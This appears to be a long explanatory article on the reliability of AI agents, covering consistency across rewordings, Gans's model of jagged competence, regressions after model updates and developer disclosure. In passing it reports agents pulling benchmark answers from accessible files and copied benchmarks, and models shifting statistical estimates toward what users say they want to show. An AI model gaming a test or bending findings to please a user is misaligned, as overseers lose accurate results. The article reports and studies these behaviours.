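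Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket to a family funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay until a tribunal ordered it to. Rabanser and colleagues argue, plausibly, that tests of predictability would have exposed the problem before customers did, though they did not test that chatbot.

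Rule-breaking became much less common in the latest models. The most frequent violation that remained was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### The limits of the study, and an objection

Two benchmarks cover very little of what people use agents for, and the team tried only one agent set-up on each. The set-up is the software that connects a model to its tools, and it can greatly affect the results. The researchers found that agents had failed every GAIA task with an .xlsx spreadsheet because their set-up lacked one software component. A manager could easily have concluded that the models were bad at spreadsheets. The researchers also found that agents could get some of the answers from a file they had access to or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. The final results come from a version with these loopholes closed.

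Twenty-six airline tasks are also very few by the standards of a reactor test. Even a perfect score would show only, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails at most about 11% of similar tasks. Running each task five times does not change this, because the repeats add no evidence about tasks outside the set. Errors in the tasks distort the other measures too. Agents looked much better calibrated on the 26 good airline tasks than on all 50, since a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

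Rabanser and colleagues do not give a probability of failure like the one for Sizewell B. They argue that calculating one requires an agreed definition of failure, a known operational profile and fixed operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these. For instance, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or encounter websites that no tester has seen. Their argument is convincing for an agent that can be asked to do anything, but a shop with a year of refund requests on file can estimate its own operational profile and decide what counts as a wrong refund.

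Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make separate measures of reliability redundant only at perfect accuracy. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. They add that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models catch up with the old ones.

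The objection is stronger than it seems from this reply. For an agent with accuracy *a*, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2*a* − 1)², which is .36 at 80% accuracy but .81 at 95% and .96 at 99%. The room for inconsistency therefore shrinks well before an agent becomes perfect. A separate consistency score adds little for a narrow function on which agents already get 99% right, but much more at accuracies between about 45% and 80%, where most of the tested agents were.

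But someone still has to deal with the failures of a highly accurate agent. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. In the refund shop, such an agent could work at level 5, with an employee approving each payment, but would be a poor candidate for level 6. Consistency alone would not qualify it, because an agent that always gets the same 10% of refunds wrong is no safer to leave alone until the shop knows which ones.

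### Right on any wording, or right on every wording

The robustness score compares two averages, so many changes in individual answers can cancel out. If a new wording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the score is still a perfect 1. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by tracking each question across several wordings. The study tested 13 models, most of them now fairly old, on factual and mathematical questions.

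An AI model wrote the rewordings, and the team discarded any that were too close to the original or that failed two automatic checks for a change of meaning. People then compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing. The models answered with deliberate randomness switched off. The results below are for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

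| Model | Right on the original wording | Right on any wording | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

GPT-4.1 was always right on 58.5% of the questions and never right on 14.3%. For the other 27.2%, the result depended on how the user phrased the question. A customer service manager who saw only the 76.3% score would not know that phrasing affected some of the results.

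A shop could also try taking a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 80% to 94% for the invented agent with independent failures. But when Faghih and colleagues took GPT-4.1's most common result across wordings, it was right on 75.1% of the questions, slightly less than with the original wording alone. This suggests that GPT-4.1's failures cluster on particular questions, where the wrong answer wins the vote. Repeated runs of the same wording might still help, since this test only compared different wordings.

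On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% by majority across wordings. About 4.3% of the questions went from right to wrong and about 4.4% from wrong to right, so the average barely changed.

The gap between "any" and "every" tends to widen as wordings are added, because each one gives the model another chance to be right once and another chance to be wrong. Some of the rewordings probably also changed the question, although Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions after a stricter check. The gap is smaller for better models. With reasoning turned on, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers, Qwen-3 32B got every original question right on a set of competition mathematics problems and averaged 97.1% across all wordings. This partly supports the view that the problem fades with enough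 capability, at least where the questions have clear answers.

Faghih and colleagues also tested a fix, telling seven models to reword a question in several ways before giving one answer. Six of the seven got more questions right, which the team presents as a success, but GPT-3.5 also got many more wrong. Its share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its share of wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it stopped declining questions it could not answer. A business that sends declined cases to an employee would be much worse off with that change. GPT-4.1 did much better, with 2.4 percentage points more right answers and only 0.2 more wrong ones. Whether the fix is worth using therefore depends on the model and on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

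### When the request hints at an answer

In the working paper *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) varied what the user hoped to find, rather than just rewording the request. They invented five years of prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger, so that the correct answer was known. After the mergers, prices rose by about 7% to 10% in three departments and did not change in three others, for an average increase of 4.17% by the end. They gave the data to 14 models with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine the effect of mergers on prices. The other two began "I want to show that" and continued with either the claim that hospitals raise prices after a merger or the claim that they did not.

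Allen and Peterson ran each combination 30 times, or 15 times for Google's models, which cost far more to run. They then repeated all the runs with the same data relabeled as shop revenue, for a total of 2,160 analyses. Another model extracted the results without being shown which request had produced each analysis, and a research assistant checked a sample.

Working from the same data, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models when the request was neutral, but their estimates fell strongly toward zero when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Across the 14 models, the more accurate ones were often more easily swayed. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can find more ways to analyze the data also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from 14 models from four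 companies and essentially one statistical problem. The shifts in the leading models are better established, since they appeared over many runs and under both sets of labels.

Allen and Peterson argue that a model can help a user who writes "I want to show" by presenting its findings sympathetically, or suggesting other analyses, without changing the estimate. This is their answer to the objection that the phrase is a legitimate instruction, and that a helpful assistant should respond by looking for supporting evidence. Their answer seems right for anyone who will act on the number. But it makes an agent that handles refunds harder to rate, because nearly every request comes from somebody who wants a particular decision. A trial with neutrally worded cases could give a figure that does not hold once real customers start arguing. Nobody has shown that refund decisions shift as the hospital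 estimates did, but a shop could easily check by running the same cases with and without the pleading.

### Human difficulty as a guide

Tasks that people find easy can be hard for AI, so a manager who has no better way to sort the work than by human difficulty may misjudge what to give the machine. GAIA uses conceptually simple questions, of which people typically get more than 90% right, because AI systems found them hard. Human difficulty is still some guide. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, mainly by how many steps and tools they need, and the agents in the Princeton study became less accurate at each higher level.

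*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with an earlier generation of models. Questions that people found easier were also easier for the models on average, but even at the lowest difficulty, users still had to check the answers. Newer models also declined fewer questions than older ones and gave more plausible but wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a highly capable system can still be unreliable. Their study and the one by Faghih and colleagues extend this work to agents and to repeated or reworded tasks. Both find improvement, but neither finds the problem solved.

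To divide a function well between an AI system and people, a manager needs to know how the two compare on each kind of case, which can't be judged only from how hard the cases are for people. In a hypothetical example, a diagnostic system gets 80% of both typical emergencies and very hard cases right, while physicians get 90% of the typical cases and 40% of the hard ones right. A hospital that sees equal numbers of both might give the typical cases to the system and the hard ones to its physicians, and 60% of its diagnoses would be right. If it did the opposite, 85% would be right.

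## Gans's model of uneven competence

The agents in the Princeton tests could do some airline tasks but not others, even though all the tasks belonged to one function. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) shows how patchy knowledge could produce such a pattern and how an average score could understate it. The paper is pure theory, with no tests of real AI systems, so its assumptions matter a great deal. But it gives a precise form to a complaint that people usually leave vague.

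### Tasks on a line

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, such as the right refund for a damaged order. Neighboring tasks tend to have similar answers, but the answer changes randomly along the line, following Brownian motion. The difference between two tasks' answers averages zero, and its variance equals the distance between the tasks.

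The AI knows the correct answer at certain points, which lie scattered at random. For a task between two of these points, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off an estimate. No better estimate is possible with what it knows, but the estimate becomes less trustworthy further from the known points. If the task is at *x* and the nearest known points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

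σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is the product of the task's distances to the two known points, divided by the length of the gap between them. It is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. In a gap of length 8, the error is 0.875 at one unit from the end and 2 in the middle. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5. The average error over a whole gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

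### Why users spend so much time in the long gaps

The known points are like the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 meters. Someone who can accept an average of up to 6 meters would wrongly decide to cross if they relied on the engineer's figure. Statisticians call this discrepancy the inspection paradox.

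The same thing happens on the line of tasks. Let λ be the density of known points, the average number per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ. The chance that a randomly chosen task falls in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the average gap around a task is the mean of the squared lengths divided by the mean length. For randomly scattered points, the mean of the squared lengths is 2/λ², so the average gap around a task is 2/λ, twice the plain average. The average error for a user is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ). A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would give an average error of only 1/(6λ).

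Doubling λ halves both figures, so the ratio between them stays at 2. Adding a pylon to the middle of every span of the bridge leaves spans of 1 and 4 meters, and the person crossing still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

### Adopting the tool with and without a map

Gans sets the payoff from using the AI on a task at 1 − σ²(*x*)/*q*, and the payoff from not using it at zero. The user's tolerance for error, *q*, is the benefit of a correct answer over not using the AI, divided by the harm from one unit of squared error. Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch.

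A user who cannot see where the AI is weak has to use it for everything or for nothing. The average error is 1/(3λ), so the average payoff is 1 − 1/(3λ*q*), and the tool is worth adopting only if

*q* ≥ 1/(3λ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 10 and a correct answer saves the refund shop $6 of staff time. The average squared error is 1/30. If each unit of squared error costs $180, errors cost an average of $6 per task, which cancels the saving. At $240 a unit, the shop loses $2 per task. But the benchmark that weights every gap equally gives an average squared error of 1/60, so a manager who trusted it would expect to gain $2 per task.

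A user who could see σ² before each task would use the AI only where it paid. Gans's formulas give these results for the shop, per task that arrives:

| Cost of a unit of squared error | AI used on every task | AI used only where it pays | Share of tasks given to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | Gains $3.00 | Gains $3.31 | 88% |
| $180 | Breaks even | Gains $2.02 | 61% |
| $360 | Loses $6.00 | Gains $1.08 | 35% |

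At $360, a manager without a map should give the system no authority, while one with a map could automate about a third of the work. The map is worth most at the break-even point. At $90 it adds only 31 cents because using the AI on everything is already worthwhile, and at $360 it adds little because too few tasks are safe to automate. Gans concludes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough, which seems right if the review costs about the same in each case.

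Real users get at most a rough version of this map. The AI in the model could calculate σ² exactly and display it, but in the Princeton airline tests, most agents' confidence ratings did not help identify failures.

### Learning the map by experience

Without a reliable warning from the system, users have to find its weak spots themselves. Gans imagines a user who tests the AI on one task after another, checks each result, and assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. After *t* tests, the user's uncertainty about the least understood kind of task is at most roughly proportional to γ/*t*, where γ is the most that *t* tests could reveal about the AI's reliability across all tasks. If reliability follows a simple pattern across tasks, γ grows slowly and the uncertainty shrinks fast. If the pattern is complicated, each new test reveals little about other tasks, and γ keeps growing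 almost as fast as *t*.

Learning takes far more tests when tasks can differ in more ways. Under one common model of a rough landscape, the rates Gans cites imply that halving the bound takes about four times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect, such as the size of the order. It takes 64 times as many if they differ in five respects, and about 2,000 times as many if they differ in ten. These rates guarantee a minimum speed of learning. Gans calls this a "speed limit", but it doesn't prove that nobody could learn faster. It is consistent with the idea that a shop with a few standard refund forms could learn how its system behaves much sooner than a person who asks a chatbot about everything.

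The calculation also assumes that the user deliberately tests the AI on the tasks where its reliability is least certain. A cautious shop would avoid those tasks. If it stops giving disputed refunds to the system after a bad month, it collects no more evidence about disputes and may never discover that a later version handles them well. Gans calls this an abstention trap. The analysis assumes that a new version is at least as good as the old one on every task, but a real update may make the AI worse at some.

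### How much depends on the assumptions

The doubling comes from random scattering. For any pattern of gaps, the ratio of the average gap a user meets to the average gap overall is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Perfectly even spacing gives a ratio of 1, the bridge example gives 1.36, and random scattering gives 2. A few very large gaps could push it far higher. Gans does not estimate the ratio for any real model, so the factor of 2 is only an illustration and is not suitable for correcting benchmark scores.

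Refund requests differ in price, wording, history and much else, so a single line is too simple to represent them. In several dimensions, the gaps become regions around each known point, and a random task is still more likely to land in a large region. The overexposure therefore remains, but the exact ratio for the error depends on details the model leaves out.

The assumption about which tasks people bring is more doubtful. Gans spreads tasks evenly along the line, so a longer gap contains more of them. In practice, common requests are probably common in the training data too, so the AI may handle them best. If people spent 80% of their time on the bridge's short spans, the average span under them would be 3.2 meters, which is better than the engineer's 5. Some benchmarks may also be harder than everyday use. Gans cites BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks that includes many rare ones by design.

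This limits the argument against a per-function rating. The shop's figure of .997 came from a trial. If the trial used a fair sample of the shop's own requests, it already included the hard ones in the right proportion, so the inspection paradox gives no reason to lower the figure. The manager still cannot tell from the figure where the failures are.

The basic model also leaves out any check on the answer itself. Gans treats easy checking as a higher tolerance for error, and later adds a paid check that reveals σ², after which the user can turn down a risky task. But a programmer can often run a test to find out whether a particular answer is wrong, which is more useful than knowing that answers of that kind tend to be wrong. Jagged competence should therefore do less harm than the model predicts in work where checks are easy and conclusive. On the other hand, the model treats a near miss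 as a small error, even though a legal citation or bank account number that is slightly wrong is useless.

### Causes other than gaps in knowledge

An experiment published in October suggests that patchy coverage is only part of the explanation. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small neural networks on an artificial game whose correct answers are known exactly. In each round, a network reads four records, each of which adds a weight to one of five slots. The first slot's total determines the round's category, which is low, neutral or high. A high round switches a hidden mode on, a low round switches it off, and a neutral round leaves it unchanged. The network has to give the odds for the next round's category, which depend on the mode. To do this well, it has to classify the first slot's total correctly and remember what happened in earlier rounds.

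On average the networks were almost perfect, with an error at least 40 times smaller than that of a predictor that ignored earlier rounds. But in specially constructed sequences, their probabilities were sometimes off by about .25, as large an error as giving the odds for the wrong mode. In a related set of runs, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 boards (sets of five totals) that a round can produce. For each network, between 88% and 100% of the boards it misread had a first-slot total within one unit of a cutoff between categories.

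Changing how information reached the prediction reduced misreadings more than adding examples near the cutoffs, which did not consistently fix them. Tsiokos took networks that had also learned to calculate the totals and fed those totals into the part that makes the prediction. With the same training data, misreadings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Networks that received the exact totals as plain numbers misread 10 to 317 boards, while those with a separate input for each possible total misread no more than two. Some networks with perfect totals still failed on particular sequences.

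Tsiokos trained three of these networks for each condition, all on one kind of game. Each network had about 40,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). It is unknown whether large language models fail for similar reasons. If they do, a refund system might read every purchase date correctly and still misapply a 30-day deadline to orders returned on day 30 or 31, though a shop could test for that error.

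Other explanations concern what developers train for. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, borrows the idea of a sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulated training environment and the real world. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because, as one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything." Hammering is harder to simulate because a small error in the forces between hand and hammer can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer. Lee argues that programming and mathematics are like walking because a computer can run a program or check a formal proof, so a model can practice on a huge scale and keep its skill outside training. But most office work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well.

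Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is that expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced. This result concerns AI research and does not show what caused the difference. Lee's account would explain the difference well, and could also apply within a single function. For example, a computer can check whether a refund follows the written policy more easily than whether a customer is telling the truth. Lee's account is less helpful in explaining why a model solves a mathematics problem in one wording but fails it in another, since mathematics is where practice should work best.

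Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, also attribute uneven competence to a missing training signal. They argue that some brain functions, such as episodic memory and the monitoring of one's own thinking, shape what people do but are hard to infer from behavior alone. A model that learns from records of human behavior would then get little practice at them. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a more general theory, in which training can make only a limited amount of adjustment to a model. Most of it goes to abilities that the training objective rewards, and the others lag unless they happen to benefit from the same adjustments. The theory assumes that an ability's gain roughly follows its share of the adjustment, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise. The part that needs evidence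 is how often training in one skill helps another.

### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

There is good evidence that abilities improve together. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, then at a correlation of 0.73, a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on a second about 77% of the time.

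Factor analysis and related methods look for a few underlying quantities that could account for the differences between models' scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%, though up to three factors did better than chance. One factor also explained 81.5% of the variance in *AGC-Bench* (2026), which scored 83 models on open-ended work in six creative domains. This shows that creative scores rise together, but it doesn't show that they rise with scores in mathematics or programming.

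The share is sometimes lower. It was 39% in *CogBattery* (2026), which gave psychological tasks to 54 models and found two dimensions. *DEPART* (2026), which tested models in several languages, found that overall differences between models explained 66.7% of the variance on language understanding. On another group of tasks, a model's score on a particular benchmark typically deviated by about 12 percentage points, twice the typical overall difference between models.

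Part of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones, since, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Reading and long division scores would likewise correlate strongly in a class that mixed six-year-olds with twelve-year-olds. A shop usually chooses among current models, and the general factor is probably less useful for comparing those.

A general factor also doesn't explain why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The first component in Epoch AI's data captured about half the variance. A weaker second component, barely distinguishable from noise, separated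 Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were relatively good at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. If that is right, a business whose work no developer has trained for will probably benefit less from each new model than the benchmarks suggest.

The general factor is very useful for choosing a model. A shop with no test of its own would do well to start with the models that score highest overall. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score and fits a curve for each benchmark that converts the score into expected performance. A shop that had tried several models on its own refund cases could fit such a curve and roughly estimate a new model's average performance on such cases.

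None of this identifies the requests that will fail. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Suppose one model gets 70% right on every benchmark and another gets 90%. A single factor explains all the differences between them, and the better model is easy to pick. Given 100 refund requests, the better model might still get ten wrong, and the weaker model might have handled all ten correctly. The general score can help the shop decide which model to rent, but it is little help in deciding which refunds an employee should approve.

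### Whether progress smooths the profile

Gans's result that scaling leaves the ratio unchanged follows from the assumption that new known points are scattered in the same random way as the old ones. Even under that assumption, most of the unevenness stops mattering to a user with a fixed tolerance for error as λ grows, because far fewer tasks exceed that tolerance. For a user who breaks even with a tool, 39% of tasks carry more error than they can tolerate. If λ doubles, the share falls to 12%, and if it doubles again, to about 1%.

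Developers can also focus on closing the long gaps. On a bridge with one 2-meter span and one 8-meter span, a new pylon in the middle of the longer span cuts the average span underfoot from 6.8 meters to 3.6, while one in the middle of the shorter span cuts it only to 6.6. The engineer's plain average falls to 3.3 meters in both cases, so a developer who wanted only to improve that figure would have no reason to prefer the long span.

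Letting a model reason for longer could also smooth the profile. Gans treats reasoning as a second, independent estimate with its own error. If that error is 0.5, combining the two estimates reduces the error in the middle of the 8-meter span from 2 to 0.4, and in the middle of the 2-meter span from 0.5 to 0.25. The error in the longer span falls from four times that in the shorter span to 1.6 times. Shu and Wei, however, predict that larger models with the same narrow training objective will improve overall but remain uneven.

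Most evidence from real systems is about averages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the areas where people still do better than AI, including long tasks that demand high reliability and problems unlike any in the training data, and finds that their advantage has been shrinking on one benchmark after another. On GAIA, the set of questions that the Princeton team also used, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% when the benchmark came out in 2023, and agents have since improved greatly. But developers can see from a published benchmark what they need to improve, so progress on it is weaker evidence about gaps that nobody has measured, such as a failure to handle an unusual clause in one shop's returns policy.

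## Model updates that fix some answers and break others

Gans analyzes how users learn a system's weak spots, assuming that a new version is at least as good as the old one on every task. In practice, a new model can score higher on average but fail on requests its predecessor handled correctly. Users who learned where the old version needed checking may check the wrong things.

The best-known early example dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The two versions had separate dated names, although *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites this as a drop "without any version change". Anyone who used the general name GPT-4 moved from one version to the other without choosing to.

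Critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replied that the study had measured a change in behavior more than a loss of ability. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, so the output would not run even if the code itself was correct. The critics were right about GPT-4's programming ability, but the change would still have broken a company's product if its software ran the output directly.

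### Counting what an update breaks

A regression is a case that an earlier version handled correctly and a later version gets wrong. Suppose the refund shop runs 1,000 past requests through two versions of a model. The old version gets 800 right and the new one 840:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 |

The average rises by four points, but 40 of the 800 requests that used to work, or 5%, now fail. Nobody could work this out from the two scores, 800 and 840, because anywhere from none to all of the new version's 160 errors could be on requests that the old version got right.

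Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic for comparing consecutive versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)]

Here *g*(*x*) is a version's outcome for request *x*, and *D* is the share of requests on which the two versions' outcomes differ. If the outcome is "right" or "wrong", the drift in the example is (80 + 40) / 1,000, or 12%. Abbas and colleagues define outcomes by type of action, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. This definition would miss a case where the updated version still pays a customer but pays the wrong amount, so they recommend scoring correctness as well. Drift can be good or bad, and measuring it is mainly useful for finding requests that someone should look at.

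The value of this update to the shop depends on which requests changed. If the 80 newly correct decisions involve $30 refunds, the 40 newly wrong ones involve $430 refunds, and the shop loses the full amount on every error, the update saves $2,400 and costs $17,200. Staff may also be slow to notice the new errors because they have seen the system handle such requests well.

Some apparent regressions may not come from the update. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and the shop runs the same version twice on 1,000 requests, about 160 will succeed only the first time and about 160 only the second. The shop should first compare the old version with itself, and attribute to the update only changes beyond the variation it finds there.

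### Predicting which answers will break

A shop could check far fewer requests after an update if it knew which ones were likely to regress. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a way to predict this in five updates to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sheng and Lu treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote short programs, all with random sampling turned off.

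The regression rate, meaning the share of previously right answers that broke, ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%:

| Update | Test | Change in average accuracy | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 points | 4.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +14.2 points | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 29.1% |
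| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

Some of these regressions are probably due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, the models had to choose an option without reasoning first, and the older versions got only 28% to 42% of the questions right. Many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses that the next version would not reliably repeat. The models are also small and fairly old, so the rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems. But they show that many individual answers can change between right and wrong even when the average score changes only modestly.

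Sheng and Lu tested warning signals that use a single version of the model and signals that compare the two versions. The simplest single-version signal is confidence, the probability that the new version gives to its chosen option or, for a longer answer, to each successive piece of text. Likelihood drift compares the versions. The new version writes an answer, and both versions calculate how probable that text is. If it is much more probable under the new version, the update has changed the model's behavior on that request. Other comparisons use the full range of probabilities at each step, or the models' internal states.

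A signal is useful only if it improves on confidence, which is easy to calculate. Sheng and Lu therefore built a predictor from the new version's confidence, added one signal at a time, and measured how well each predictor ranked regressions above answers that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Score from confidence alone | Change after adding likelihood drift |
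|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | .82 to .85 | Not applicable |
| GSM8K | .62 to .78 | −.065 to +.037 |
| MATH | .57 to .68 | −.007 to +.079 |
| HumanEval (programming) | .42 to .80 | −.112 to +.215 |
| MBPP (programming) | .62 to .79 | −.023 to +.103 |

The ranges cover the five updates. Confidence worked well for multiple-choice questions, while likelihood drift and related signals helped most often with programming and harder mathematics. Even in those two areas, a signal that improved predictions for one update could worsen them for another, and combining several signals rarely beat using the best single one.

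Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer depends on one choice, so the model's confidence in that choice is informative. But a model can write a whole program fluently and with high confidence, and the program can still fail because of one line. Small samples are another likely reason for the uneven results in programming, since each update produced only 10 to 17 regressions on HumanEval.

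On multiple choice, updates mostly broke answers the old version was unsure of, but on HumanEval the old version's confidence was little better than chance at identifying regressions. A business therefore could not rely on catching regressions by rechecking only the cases where the old version had been unsure.

These scores also depend on knowing which of the old version's answers were right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between .59 and .63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. A direct measure of how far the answer probabilities had moved between versions scored higher, at .67 to .77.

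A shop that rents a closed model usually can't see its internal states or full probabilities, but it can run the old and new versions and compare their decisions. In the worked example, the versions would disagree on between 120 and 240 requests, depending on how often they made different mistakes on the 120 requests that both got wrong. An employee who reviewed every disagreement would find all 40 regressions, which would take a lot of checking but much less than reviewing all 1,000 requests.

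Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In three trials, the better signal caught 29% to 40% of the regressions, compared with about 10% for random selection. But only one trial produced a clear gain in overall accuracy, of 1.8 points, because the old version failed some requests that the new one had handled correctly. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team using this method in practice would probably do worse.

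Developers could reduce regressions before release. Sheng and Lu cite Jessica Echterhoff and co-authors, who trained a small add-on to make a new model version more compatible with the old one. Customers could not do this themselves for a closed model.

### An apparent decline on a test of safety research

It can be hard to tell whether newer models have become worse at a task or the test is just noisy. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance (50%) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

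The test has 92 pairs of proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. This filtering mattered a great deal because researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% therefore describes agreement on relatively clear cases. It is also an estimate that combines scores from researchers who had often rated only one of the two proposals. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

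Even in August, the 60% score was an exception. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and almost all, including the recent Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing could produce. A guessing model's score on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, so if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. This calculation is rough because the same proposals appear in several pairs and the team averaged each model's answers over different prompts and orderings. Still, a fall from 60% to 50% needs no explanation beyond chance, especially when the two scores come from different companies' models.

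Changes to the prompt could also move a score by that much. Fable 5 scored 46% when given only the task and 60% when also given the researchers' scoring guide. Opus 5 scored 51% with the guide, but 41% when the team added examples of researchers' preferences. A rerun would have to match the original prompts closely before anyone could attribute a difference to the models.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 60% and 69% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that in these pairs, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question, despite instructions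 in the researchers' guide to avoid this. Removing the question raised the models' scores on these pairs by 17 points. A similar bias could push a newer model below chance without any loss of research ability, although nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-6.2 Astra.

For now, the test explains the apparent decline better than the models do. Establishing a regression would require giving successive models from one developer the same pairs with the same prompts, and showing that more right answers turned wrong between models than between repeated runs of one model. More pairs would help, and giving the human judges more time might too. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

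### What developers disclose

A shop can compare versions only if it knows the model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about changes to deployed models. They also examined seven companies that host other developers' models. They asked 29 questions about each developer, on topics such as version names, change records and the retirement of old models. One of them scored the answers using public documents and ordinary access to the services, and the other checked whether the evidence justified the scores. They also used archived web pages to see what the documents had contained up to a year earlier.

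The average score was 16.4 out of 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual practices are more informative:

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered version names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a record of changes | 8 of 9 |
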